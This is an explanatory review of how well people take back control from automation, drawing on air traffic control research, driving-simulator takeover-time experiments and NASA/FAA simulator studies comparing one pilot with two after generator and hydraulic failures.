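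Klein's evidence comes from commanders' memories of their own decisions, and people may forget options they considered briefly. Fire commanders also watch the fire from the time they arrive, whereas an operator taking over from automation may have seen almost nothing of the situation. In a 2009 paper, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of expert intuition, agreed on when to trust it. The environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert needs enough practice and feedback to learn them. The situations that advanced automation returns to people may not meet either condition.

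### Why more capable automation might make takeovers harder

As an automated system improves, it usually learns to handle the common problems first. Suppose there are 100 problems, of which 90 take an operator 60 seconds each and 10 take 260 seconds each. If the operator has 200 seconds for each problem, they solve 90 and fail at 10, and the average problem takes 80 seconds. A better system then handles all 90 easy problems itself. Only the 10 hard problems now reach the operator, so the average rises to 260 seconds and the operator fails at all of them.

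None of the problems has become harder, however, and there are still 10 failures. The operator's job looks much worse only because the easy problems are gone. Better automation would cause more failures only if it had some other effect, such as making people slower at the remaining problems or leaving them less time.

Automation can make people slower by taking away practice, as Bainbridge argued. An operator who still handled the 90 easy problems might need less than 260 seconds for a hard one. Nylin and colleagues also point out that the person taking over has to understand both the situation and what the automation was doing about it, which can take longer than handling the situation without automation from the start.

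People also tend to check a reliable system less. The National Research Council's panel cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people who relied on consistently reliable automation were worse at detecting failures than people doing the same task by hand. The effect was greatest when they had other tasks to do. Some researchers use the term "control problem" for this complacency and the related difficulties of following a fast system, staying attentive and keeping up one's skills. The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough that people stop checking it but not reliable enough for that to be safe, because people stay alert when a system fails often, and a system that almost never fails needs little supervision.

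*Human control of AI systems* argues that the complexity of the tasks AI can perform makes the problem of operators being out of the loop more urgent. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* goes further, arguing that nobody can understand and oversee every part of such a system, let alone intervene meaningfully. If so, a second person would help only if the two knew about different parts.

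### Air traffic control after a failure

In air traffic control, automation can affect both the time controllers need to restore safe separation after it fails and the time they have to do so. The National Research Council's panel compared these two times for a failure during live traffic and argued that safety depends on the margin between them.

Airlines want to fit more flights into the same airspace, and automation may make that possible. If aircraft fly closer together, controllers have less time to respond to a failure. They also have fewer solutions, and in the extreme case none, because there are fewer gaps into which they can direct an aircraft. Controllers may also need more time to respond, because the traffic is more complex, they are less aware of it and their manual skills have faded.

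Two aircraft flying directly towards each other at 480 knots each approach at 16 nautical miles a minute. If they start 40 miles apart, they will reach the five-mile minimum separation in about 131 seconds; if they start 20 miles apart, they will reach it in about 56. Halving the distance cuts the time by more than half because the five-mile minimum stays the same. Controllers have less time than this, since they have to reach the pilots by radio and the aircraft have to turn. Most conflicts develop more slowly than a head-on approach.

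The amount of traffic at the time of the failure therefore matters a great deal. The panel noted that losing radar at a busy time is far more serious than losing it at three in the morning. The kind of failure matters as well. Controllers have little time to prepare for a sudden failure, but they notice it, whereas they may miss a sensor that gradually becomes less accurate.

The panel had some evidence that automation reduces controllers' awareness. It cited a 1997 study by Isaac, which linked the automatic updating of flight strips, the records controllers keep of each flight, to a loss of situation awareness when radar failed. But the panel described its curve of rising recovery time as "plausible, but hypothetical", and some of its reasoning weighs against the curve. Automation can raise capacity without changing density by spreading out flights that would otherwise bunch together. A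 better display can improve awareness. Controllers who get used to automatic forecasts may become worse at making their own but better at resolving conflicts because their information is better. The panel also described simulator experiments by Hilburn (1996), in which each additional level of automated help reduced the workload of experienced controllers.

The panel also assumed that a team of controllers would deal with the failure. It thought recovery time would depend strongly on how much team members could back each other up, on individual skill, and on whether anyone expected the failure. A lone controller has no such backup. Half of all responses take longer than the median, and the panel warned that planning for the median response time can have very different implications from planning for the longest.

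### Processes that run faster than people

In air traffic control, the aircraft fly at the same speed whoever is directing them, but some automated systems also make the process they control faster. Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, argues in *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* that human contact with increasingly independent machines is becoming "progressively more diminished and remote", and perhaps has to. Speed is one reason it might have to. If an agent takes ten actions a second and a person needs two seconds to check each one, the person can check only 100 of the 2,000 actions the agent takes in 200 seconds.

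Hancock proposes that designers impose constraints on these systems that favour people, though he is not optimistic that society will do so. *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions* (2021), a commentary on a later paper by Hancock, summarises his view that truly independent machines would bring great promise and existential threats, and that people should prepare in advance for harmful actions. Such preparation is the only form of control left if nobody can intervene in time.

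*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023) describes software that fights malware on a computer and may have to delete or quarantine other programs to do so. A wrong deletion could damage the computer, but doing nothing could be worse. The chapter concludes that a person would have even less chance of successfully overriding this software than a driver has of taking over a self-driving car, because driving has become fairly natural for people. It also concludes that intervening directly in the software's fast-paced operation would be unwise. This is an argument from analogy and does not measure how often people would succeed. But stopping the software would not give a person more time, because the malware would keep running.

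Work on military systems raises the same concern. *Meaningful human command* (2023) treats the speed of autonomous systems as a significant risk to human control, and proposes slowing fast systems down in simulations so that people can work through the decisions beforehand. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* divides human control into understanding, time and the ability to intervene, and argues that having to make many decisions quickly takes away the time. It compares the number of options a system can generate with the time a person needs to assess them. If a person takes 40 seconds to assess each option, as in the earlier example, ten options take 400 seconds. A hurried operator would have to trust the machine's ranking or ignore most of the list.

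Speed can also help the operator, because a fast system may stabilise a process before a person notices the warning.

### The dispute over the lumberjack effect

Researchers disagree about whether more automation makes people perform worse when it fails. This proposed effect is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, mainly on the basis of their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies. In those studies, people with more automation performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they also had less situation awareness, and their performance suffered more when the automation failed.

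In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that this evidence is of little use for understanding professionals doing complex work. Only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students. In one of those four, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested working air traffic controllers and, according to Jamieson and Skraaning, found no relation between the degree of automation and the controllers' performance, workload or situation awareness, even when they had to return to manual control.

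Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation are a useful concept. The National Research Council's panel used a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Real systems often do not fit on it. Several airlines tried to define levels for their pilots and gave up, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations. If levels are not a useful concept, asking whether "more" automation makes takeovers harder is too vague, because one system might take over the flying but show the pilot clearly what it is doing, while another might do less but hide it.

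In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. A computer helped the operators run procedures, with different degrees of automation. More automation did not make the operators worse at dealing with failures, and it improved their situation awareness on the researchers' measure.

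Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed in this experiment, while the automation helping the operators kept working. This is a serious objection, because there is little reason to expect more help from a working computer to make people worse at fixing a valve. Wickens and colleagues also argue that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in performance.

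So the nuclear experiment is weak evidence about takeovers, but there are still too few studies with professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces. Simulator sessions are also too short to show what happens when operators lose practice over several years, and that loss is a large part of the case against highly capable automation.

### Rarer takeovers and earlier warnings

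More capable automation may prevent accidents by making takeovers rarer, even if it makes each one harder. Suppose an older system hands back control 1,000 times a year and operators fail 1% of the time, which gives 10 failures. A newer one hands back control 100 times and operators fail 5% of the time, which gives 5. The newer system would be worse overall only if operators failed more than 10% of the time, or if the remaining failures were much more harmful. An organisation could also lose the benefit if it removed the second operator because there were fewer failures.

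Operators don't inevitably lose practice and awareness either. In a flight-simulation study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), described by the National Research Council's panel, people monitored an automated display of engine status. When they had to do the task by hand for 10 minutes in the middle of the session, they became about 66% better at detecting malfunctions after the automation resumed, and the benefit lasted about 20 minutes. People are also bad at watching for faint or subtle signals but can be very good at noticing clear ones. In a 100-minute experiment by Loeb and Binford (1963), listeners missed about 70% of sounds barely louder than the background, but only about 1% of sounds somewhat louder still.

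Better automation may also warn people earlier. In the 200-second example, a warning that came 60 seconds sooner would give the person working alone exactly the 260 seconds they need. But earlier warnings rest on longer forecasts, which are less certain, so they are likely to include more false alarms. False alarms can be common even with an accurate device. In the panel's example, the device detects 99.9% of dangerous situations and gives a false alarm in 5.9% of safe ones. If only one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, about one alarm in 60 is real. Operators may then wait longer to respond, as Kerstholt's students did, and lose the time the earlier warning gave them.

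Nylin and colleagues propose that the automation should consult the controller before it reaches its limit, instead of handing over the whole task afterwards. In their example, the system would ask about the turn towards the neighbouring airspace while the left turn was still possible. It would time the question by monitoring what the controller was doing, and then carry out the controller's decision itself. The controller would only have to answer one question, not rebuild the whole traffic picture. The automation they describe does not exist yet, so they scripted the case in a simulator. The approach also depends on the system detecting in time that it is nearing its limit, which it could not do in a sudden failure like the one over Hawaii.

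## Experiments on drivers taking back control

The times in the 200-second emergency were invented. Researchers have measured real times mostly in driving, where one person usually has to manage the takeover alone and a simulator can give every participant the same emergency. Most of these experiments concern conditional automation, or Level 3, in which the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as on a motorway. The driver may look away from the road but must take over on request.

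### What happens in a trial

In a typical trial, the participant sits in a simulator, practises for a few minutes and then lets the car drive itself along a motorway. While it drives, they read, play a game or do another task that keeps their eyes off the road. After a while the car sounds a tone and displays a takeover request, usually because something is blocking the lane ahead. The researchers place the obstacle so that the car would reach it in a set number of seconds, called the time budget. At 120 km/h, a 7-second budget puts the obstacle about 233 metres away. The participant then has to brake or steer round it.

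Cameras and sensors record when the participant looks up, touches the wheel, and brakes or steers. People often nudge the wheel as they take hold of it, so researchers commonly ignore any input smaller than 2 degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel. The takeover time ends at the first larger input. Researchers also measure how well the driver did, for instance how hard they braked, whether they checked their mirrors and how close they came to a collision. Researchers have no agreed standard, and the measures can conflict. For example, a driver who brakes violently may stay a long way from the obstacle but endanger the car behind.

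### Five seconds against seven

Some early studies recommended giving drivers 3 to 5 seconds to take over. According to *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021), this figure came from the average times of expert drivers who were just waiting to do so. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) instead tested 32 BMW employees who were busy with a visual task on a screen. They told the employees that the automation was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless the car signalled them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash in the right lane, just as the signal sounded. Half of the drivers were 5 seconds from the crash and half were 7. The middle lane was empty, so they could either stop or change lanes. Another group drove the same road by hand, with no warning.

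Drivers given 5 seconds to take back control made their first deliberate input after 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 seconds for those given 7. The drivers with more time therefore used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds before acting and had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. Those with 5 seconds checked their mirrors and blind spots less and braked more, and two of them swerved onto the hard shoulder. Even with 7 seconds, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and the rest would have been in danger if another car had been there.

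Simple mechanics explains part of this. A driver travelling at speed *v* who starts to brake *t* seconds before reaching an obstacle can stop just short of it with a steady deceleration of:

deceleration = *v* ÷ (2*t*)

At 120 km/h, the average driver in the 5-second group had 2.9 seconds left after reacting and would have had to brake at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. The average driver in the 7-second group had 4.1 seconds left and would have needed 4.1 m/s². If the drivers with 5 seconds had reacted as slowly as those with 7, they would have needed 7.9 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. A short time budget therefore forces drivers to act sooner, and they do so by looking at less. Gold and colleagues also think that many drivers braked to gain time to decide.

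The experiment is weaker evidence about the difference between 5 and 7 seconds than its fame suggests. The hardest acceleration in any direction averaged 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds and 5.7 with 7. With only 28 drivers in the analysis, that difference could easily be chance. The contrast with manual driving was clearer, although there were only 13 manual drivers. They averaged 2.9 m/s² with 5 seconds and 1.8 with 7. Two extra seconds did not make up for having been out of the loop. As Gold and colleagues point out, drivers taking over from automation with 7 seconds manoeuvred more roughly than manual drivers with 5, despite having more time left when they acted.

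### Taking over without urgency

Many takeovers are not emergencies. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The simulated car travelled at 70 mph while the drivers read a newspaper in one condition and monitored the car in the other. According to Claims Journal (2017), the drivers were aged 20 to 52, and the requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

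The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. At 70 mph, a car would travel about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. The researchers advised designers to consider the whole range of times, not just the average.

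But the driver who took 25.7 seconds may have needed much less time. With no hazard ahead, a driver could reasonably finish a paragraph first, like the imaginary e-mail writer in Janssen and colleagues' example. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review in which drivers without time pressure typically took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under it. Takeover time therefore depends partly on the deadline, so a designer can't look it up as a fixed property of the driver and add a margin. Kerstholt's students similarly waited longer before stepping in on slow declines.

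### The range of takeover times

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no single takeover time applies to all situations. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which the studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. They also calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those takeovers happened in real cars, presumably with test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

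Dense traffic clearly slows takeover. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds to take back control in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic, while a phone conversation added less than half a second. Age made no significant difference in that experiment, but in another, older drivers took 4.3 seconds and younger drivers 3.6. Liang and colleagues list 23 factors that affect takeover time. Many are connected, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

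Takeover times also have a long tail on the slow side, because nobody can respond in much less than half a second but a distracted driver can take almost any amount of time. In a hypothetical group of ten drivers, eight take 2 seconds to act, one takes 4 and one takes 12, for an average of 3.2 seconds. If the manoeuvre then takes 4 seconds, a designer who plans for the average driver will allow 7.2 seconds, and two of the ten will run out of time. Those two need 8 and 16 seconds, so a small safety margin would give only the faster one enough time.

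Each figure in the meta-analysis is an average over many people, which partly hides this tail of slow responses. The slowest response in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took longer than the highest study average in the meta-analysis.

An average response time also leaves out drivers who never respond. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues had the car ask drivers to start monitoring it 6 seconds before a possible hazard. Two seconds later, a pedestrian stepped into the lane or a trailer rolled into it. Drivers who intervened did so an average of 2.1 seconds after the hazard appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds for people driving manually. But drivers who were only watching did nothing in 10 of 33 cases. Those who also had their hands on the wheel did nothing in 2 of 20, though the difference may be due to chance. Some participants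 had expected the car to deal with the hazard itself.

### Budgets that are too short or too long

In the review's examples, researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because the researchers tested different situations and partly because they had different goals. One group wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, and settled on 10 seconds. Another asked older people, who preferred 45 seconds to 15.

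Drivers with a longer time budget wait only slightly longer before their first input. In one experiment, drivers with a 3-second budget first acted after 2.1 seconds on average, and drivers with 15 seconds acted after 3.1. In two other experiments, about 3 extra seconds made almost no difference to when drivers acted. Most of the benefit of a longer budget must therefore come after the first input, when drivers can look around, decide whether to change lanes, and steer more gently.

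Liang and colleagues call this remaining time the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

Across the studies that gave enough detail, the average takeover time, measured to the driver's first input, was 2.65 seconds. The time budgets the researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6 seconds after that input, more than twice as long.

Liang and colleagues also argue that a time budget can be too long. They describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows, level off once drivers have all the time they can use, and then slowly get worse. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and go back to what they were doing. A very early request also interrupts automated driving sooner than necessary, which may annoy the driver.

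The inverted U is a proposal, and nobody has measured the whole curve. The decline it predicts at long time budgets is mostly in comfort and efficiency, since Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high even when the budget is unnecessarily long. However, in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues found benefits from a long warning when they compared takeover requests given 5 and 50 seconds ahead. Their 16 drivers controlled their speed better and were more aware of the situation after the longer warning, though the takeovers were not urgent. A long warning probably helps only if the driver uses it to prepare.

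### The same seven seconds in different traffic

The simplest policy is to give every driver the same time budget for taking back control. Mercedes-Benz, for example, allows 10 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested a fixed budget of 7 seconds on 57 drivers in a simulator. Each driver took back control nine times at 100 km/h and had to change lanes each time to avoid a collision ahead. Traffic density was 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre.

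Before each request, the drivers did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty. They watched a blue box move around a screen and pressed a button when it returned to the position it had been in a set number of steps earlier. At the hardest level this was two steps, so they had to remember the last two positions and update them at each step.

The 7 seconds drivers had was enough to avoid a crash in all nine situations, but denser traffic made every measure worse. Drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision, felt less safe and wanted more time. The memory task had a smaller effect. It reduced the margin before a collision and made drivers feel less safe and less satisfied, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked, how sharply they steered or how much time they wanted.

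Liang and colleagues found that drivers did best with a takeover buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. However, the researchers gave every driver 7 seconds rather than assigning different buffers. The buffer was the time left after the driver acted, so a driver had to act within 2 seconds to have at least 5 seconds left. Drivers who act that fast may be more alert or skilful than others, which could explain why they also drove better. The experiment also cannot show that buffers longer than 6 seconds bring no further benefit, because hardly any driver could have acted fast enough to have one.

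### Adapting the budget to the driver

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should set a budget for each takeover. It would predict the driver's takeover time, add a suitable buffer and make the request that far in advance. To choose the buffer, they asked the drivers after each takeover how much more or less time they would have liked. Slower drivers wanted longer budgets. Grouping the drivers by takeover time gave this approximate relationship, in seconds:

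preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

A driver who took 2 seconds to act would want about 7.9 seconds in total, and one who took 5 would want about 10.4. The buffer these drivers wanted beyond the time they took to act was fairly stable, at about 6.35 seconds for those who acted within 3 seconds and 5.30 for the rest. Liang and colleagues turned these two figures into a rule in which the car adds the matching buffer to the takeover time it predicts, so a prediction of 2 seconds gives the driver 8.35 seconds.

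Under the rule, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.5 seconds gets only 8.8. A working system would need to smooth out this drop, since the slower driver should not get less time.

Liang and colleagues compared the rule with a fixed budget of 7 seconds. The rule's budgets were closer to what drivers said they wanted, with an average error 13% smaller. This gain is modest, and the test favored the rule because its buffers came from the same drivers' preferences. Most drivers also wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed budget would probably have done better too. The participants never drove with an adaptive budget, so the experiment gives some idea of what people would like but does not show that adapting the budget makes takeovers safer.

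The proposal also depends on predicting takeover time before the request. Liang and colleagues judge in their review that steering wheel and pedal sensors are already well tested for this. Eye-tracking cameras predict delay well but work poorly in bad lighting or when something blocks their view. Heart-rate monitors and similar devices are less reliable. The buffer allows for some errors. If the car predicts 2 seconds and the driver takes 6, 2.35 seconds remain, but if the driver takes 12, the car reaches the obstacle before the driver takes over.

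How early a car detects a problem also limits how much warning it can give. To give the driver a budget of 9.35 seconds at 100 km/h, it must detect the problem 260 metres away. Liang and colleagues accept that their proposal is mainly for non-urgent situations. If another car suddenly cuts in, the system has no spare time to give the driver.

### When awareness and steady steering return

A driver's first input is a poor indicator of how well they understand the road, so researchers have to measure separately when that understanding returns. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and pressed the takeover switch faster. But situation awareness explained little more of the variation in takeover time once the researchers had accounted for spare mental capacity.

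Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath (2017), in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tracked the eyes, hands and feet of 60 people aged 20 to 76. Some drove manually, some monitored the automation, some read, and some played Tetris, chosen because it is hard to stop playing. The researchers recorded when 90% of the drivers had completed each step of taking back control, which takes better account of slow drivers than an average does. They used the first glances at a mirror and at the speedometer as signs that the driver was starting to understand the situation.

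Samuel and colleagues (2016) tested whether drivers could anticipate a hazard that was not yet visible (*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*). The study returned control to drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached the hazard, and compared their results with those of people who had been driving all along.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested people without having them drive. They showed 34 participants animated videos, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road with four or six other cars. The participants then placed the cars on a map from memory and said whether each was faster or slower than their own. With longer videos, they placed the cars more accurately, but this improvement levelled off before 20 seconds, while their speed judgments were still improving at 20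 seconds.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation during a long motorway drive and measured how much 37 drivers wandered within their lane over the next minute.

| What the driver had done or regained | Time | Study |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate input, on average | 2.1 to 2.9 seconds | Gold and colleagues |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, 90% of Tetris players | 6 to 7 seconds | Kuehn and colleagues |
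| Automation off, 90% of Tetris players | 7 to 8 seconds | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Anticipation of a hidden hazard as good as in manual driving | At least 8 seconds | Samuel and colleagues |
| Knowledge of where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
| First glances at mirror and speedometer, 90% of Tetris players | 12 to 15 seconds | Kuehn and colleagues |
| Knowledge of the other cars' relative speeds | 20 seconds or more | Lu and colleagues |
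| Steady position in the lane | 35 to 40 seconds | Merat and colleagues |

These figures come from different people doing different tasks, so they do not form a single timeline, but their order is still informative. Most Tetris players in Kuehn and colleagues' experiment had switched off the automation several seconds before the slower ones first looked in a mirror. Those drivers were driving at motorway speed without having checked what was behind them.

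Some of the longer times make the problem look worse than it is. People driving by hand also take time to look in the mirror after a warning, and Kuehn and colleagues put the extra delay from automation at up to 5 seconds. In Lu and colleagues' videos, every car's speed was within 9 km/h of the participant's. A car approaching at twice the speed would be more important and easier to notice. A driver who drifts slightly within the lane for half a minute is usually in no danger.

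Drivers can also respond well to a simple hazard before they understand the whole scene. In Kuehn and colleagues' study, when a hazard appeared immediately after the takeover request, drivers who had been using automation braked as promptly as manual drivers and kept at least as far from the car in front. The most distracted drivers drove somewhat slower afterwards, as if they knew they had missed something. Collisions and near misses were about as common after automated driving as in manual driving.

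The car helped by staying in control after the request until the driver switched the automation off, and by stopping if nobody did so within 10 seconds. Such a stop is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which an automated vehicle brings itself to a safer state without relying on a person. The car had to stop itself for some participants, so even 10 seconds was not enough for every driver to take over.

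### Simulators and expected requests

Participants can't be hurt in a simulator crash, so they may respond more slowly or carelessly than they would on a road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road experiment in which drivers responded faster than in simulators, and research in which drivers became faster over several rides. Simulator times may therefore overestimate how long experienced users of a real system take to respond.

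Other features of the experiments probably make the measured times too short. Participants know that a request is coming, and they often do not wait long for it. Liang and colleagues' drivers switched on the automation nine times and got a request within a minute each time, with instructions to drop the memory task immediately. A driver who has used the system for months without a problem may be much less ready. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, warn that results depend heavily on such instructions, the traffic and what the automation does.

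Merat and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much expectation matters. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. After the regular switch-offs, drivers kept their eyes on the road more steadily, and from about 10 seconds onwards they also steered more steadily. But the irregular switch-offs happened only when drivers were already looking away, so it is hard to separate the effect of surprise from that of inattention.

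Prolonged automated driving with little to do also makes people sleepier and less ready to take over, according to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026). Its experiment therefore used 20 minutes of monotonous driving, which is still short compared with a long motorway journey. Each of Kuehn and colleagues' drives lasted about 5 minutes.

The automation in these trials also detects its own limits unrealistically well. Kuehn and colleagues' system recognised every hazard and never gave a false alarm. A real system can miss a hazard and give no useful warning, as in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A time budget is of little use in such a case, because the driver has to notice the problem before the takeover can begin.

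### Hazards with an obvious cause

The hazards in these experiments are simple. A wrecked car is in the lane, and the driver can brake or go round it. Drivers can see the wreck through the windscreen and usually know both responses from years of ordinary driving. Liang and colleagues suggest that slow and fast drivers in the 2025 experiment may have wanted similar buffers because the manoeuvre was always the same lane change.

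In the hypothetical 200-second emergency, one person needed 260 seconds, including 180 to diagnose the fault and assess three options. Driving trials leave out nearly all of that work. Drivers do not have to compare conflicting instruments, work out which of several systems has failed, or predict the effects of an action an hour later. Designers therefore cannot use the measured times to determine how long an operator would need to diagnose a complex fault, and multiplying those times by some factor would be guesswork.

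Some patterns from the driving experiments may apply to other kinds of automation better than the numbers do. An operator who has been out of the loop is likely to touch the controls before understanding the situation, and to check less when time is short. A driver can often do this without harm because braking is a reasonable response to most hazards, but an operator facing an unfamiliar fault may have no safe action until they find the cause.

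## Flight-simulator experiments comparing one pilot with two

The driving experiments all tested lone drivers, so they cannot show how much a second person would help. Airliners have two pilots, so researchers can use a simulator to compare one pilot with two. The emergencies are also more complex than a blocked lane, since a failed generator or hydraulic system takes minutes of checklists and decisions to deal with. However, the pilots in these studies took over from an ordinary autopilot, and the one at the controls had usually been following the flight. The experiments are therefore much better tests of working alone than of taking over from advanced automation.

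### The NASA and FAA experiment

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran the most direct comparison. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, describes the experiment. Thirty-six pilots from five airlines, paired into 18 crews, spent two days flying a Boeing 737-800 simulator of the standard airlines use for training. Each crew began with a normal flight from Denver to Albuquerque and later flew the same route with six different failures. A live controller answered the radio, and a researcher played the airline's dispatcher. On every flight the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that can supply spare electricity, was out of service, which gave the pilots more to do.

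The researchers compared three crew arrangements. In the first, both pilots worked throughout. In the second, the first officer flew while the captain rested, unable to see or hear what was happening, and the captain returned two minutes after the first warning. In the third, one pilot did everything. For each failure, six crews flew in each arrangement, for a total of 18 flights per failure.

Two of the six failures gave no warning at first. Two others, the generator and hydraulic failures described below, set off warning lights and left one autopilot working. The remaining two left no autopilot working and were probably harder for a lone pilot.

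### A broken generator drive

In the first of these failures, the shaft driving the left generator broke at 36,000 feet, about 15 minutes before the descent. The other generator could not carry the whole load, so the aircraft began switching off equipment in a changing pattern. It did not show the pilots this pattern, and their training does not usually cover it.

Lights came on across the overhead panel. Three, DRIVE, SOURCE OFF and TRANSFER BUS OFF, each had a checklist. The DRIVE checklist was critical because pilots use it to disconnect the broken drive before it can do more damage or start a fire.

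| Result | Two pilots | Captain resting at first | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the DRIVE checklist first | 50% (3 of 6) | 17% (1 of 6) | 17% (1 of 6) |
| Had run it by landing | 67% (4 of 6) | 33% (2 of 6) | 33% (2 of 6) |
| Average time to start any electrical checklist | About 100 seconds | 241 seconds | About 100 seconds |
| Cabin lost pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Flying pilot's average safety rating (1 is best, 7 is worst) | 1.75 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
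| Landed safely | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

One lone pilot ran no checklist because flying, talking to the controller and dealing with the failures took up all his attention. The average of 100 seconds therefore covers only the five lone pilots who started one. They were as quick as full crews but more often began with the wrong checklist. Drivers show a similar pattern when they touch the controls promptly but don't yet understand the road.

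The crews with a resting captain mostly waited for him to return. After subtracting the two minutes that the experiment kept him away, they still started about 20 seconds later than the other crews, because the first officer had to brief him. This delay is close to the 30 seconds allowed for a briefing in the invented 200-second emergency.

A second pilot helped much less in preventing the loss of cabin pressure. The units that pump air into the cabin kept tripping off as the power came and went, and the crew had to keep resetting them. On seven of the 18 flights the crew didn't reset them often enough, and a warning horn sounded. Only two of those seven crews put on oxygen masks, and none of the lone pilots did. On the worst flight the horn sounded at 15,420 feet, and the aircraft took more than three and a half minutes to descend to 10,000 feet. Some pilots said putting on a mask would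 have taken time, and some said that in a real aircraft they would have noticed earlier because their ears would have popped.

All 18 crews carried on to Albuquerque, which was the sensible choice because the alternative, Santa Fe, had the same weather and a shorter runway. The failure therefore gave them little need to weigh options. Unlike the Hawaiian pilot, all six lone pilots also declared an emergency, so the controller knew they needed help.

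### Which of these differences could be chance

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05, where *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the crew arrangement had no effect. The difference in time to the first checklist was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), but it arose because the crews with a resting captain were slow, and Kramer and colleagues considered it unimportant in practice. The difference in safety ratings was also barely significant (*p* = 0.048). Lone pilots rated their workload at 67 out of 100, while the flying pilots in the other arrangements gave average ratings in the forties, but that difference was not significant. When researchers test many measures, about one in 20 will reach significance by chance even if the crew arrangement has no effect, so results this close to 0.05 are weak evidence.

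The paper reports no statistical test for its most striking result, the choice of checklist, but a rough one is possible. Of the 12 crews in the two-pilot and one-pilot arrangements, four chose the DRIVE checklist first. If the 12 crews were divided at random into two groups of six, there would be a 55% chance of splitting those four at least as unevenly as three to one. The corresponding chance for the figures at landing is 57%. An experiment would need about 30 flights in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 50% and 17%. This one had six, so it could easily have missed a large benefit from the second pilot.

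Kramer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, after this failure, "single pilot operations are not acceptable" in today's cockpit. That may be right, but it is based mostly on the pilots' own ratings and the mistakes the researchers saw them make.

### A hydraulic leak

The evidence from another of the six failures is stronger. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, describe a large leak that emptied one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems about five minutes before the descent. Full crews started the correct checklist after 0.9 minutes on average, compared with around three minutes for lone pilots and for crews whose captain was resting (*p* = 0.003). The captain's two-minute absence explains most of the delay in the latter crews. The lone pilots were delayed because the failure had disconnected the autopilot,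 so they had to fly by hand at first, and because they were slow to get hold of the handbook and find the right page.

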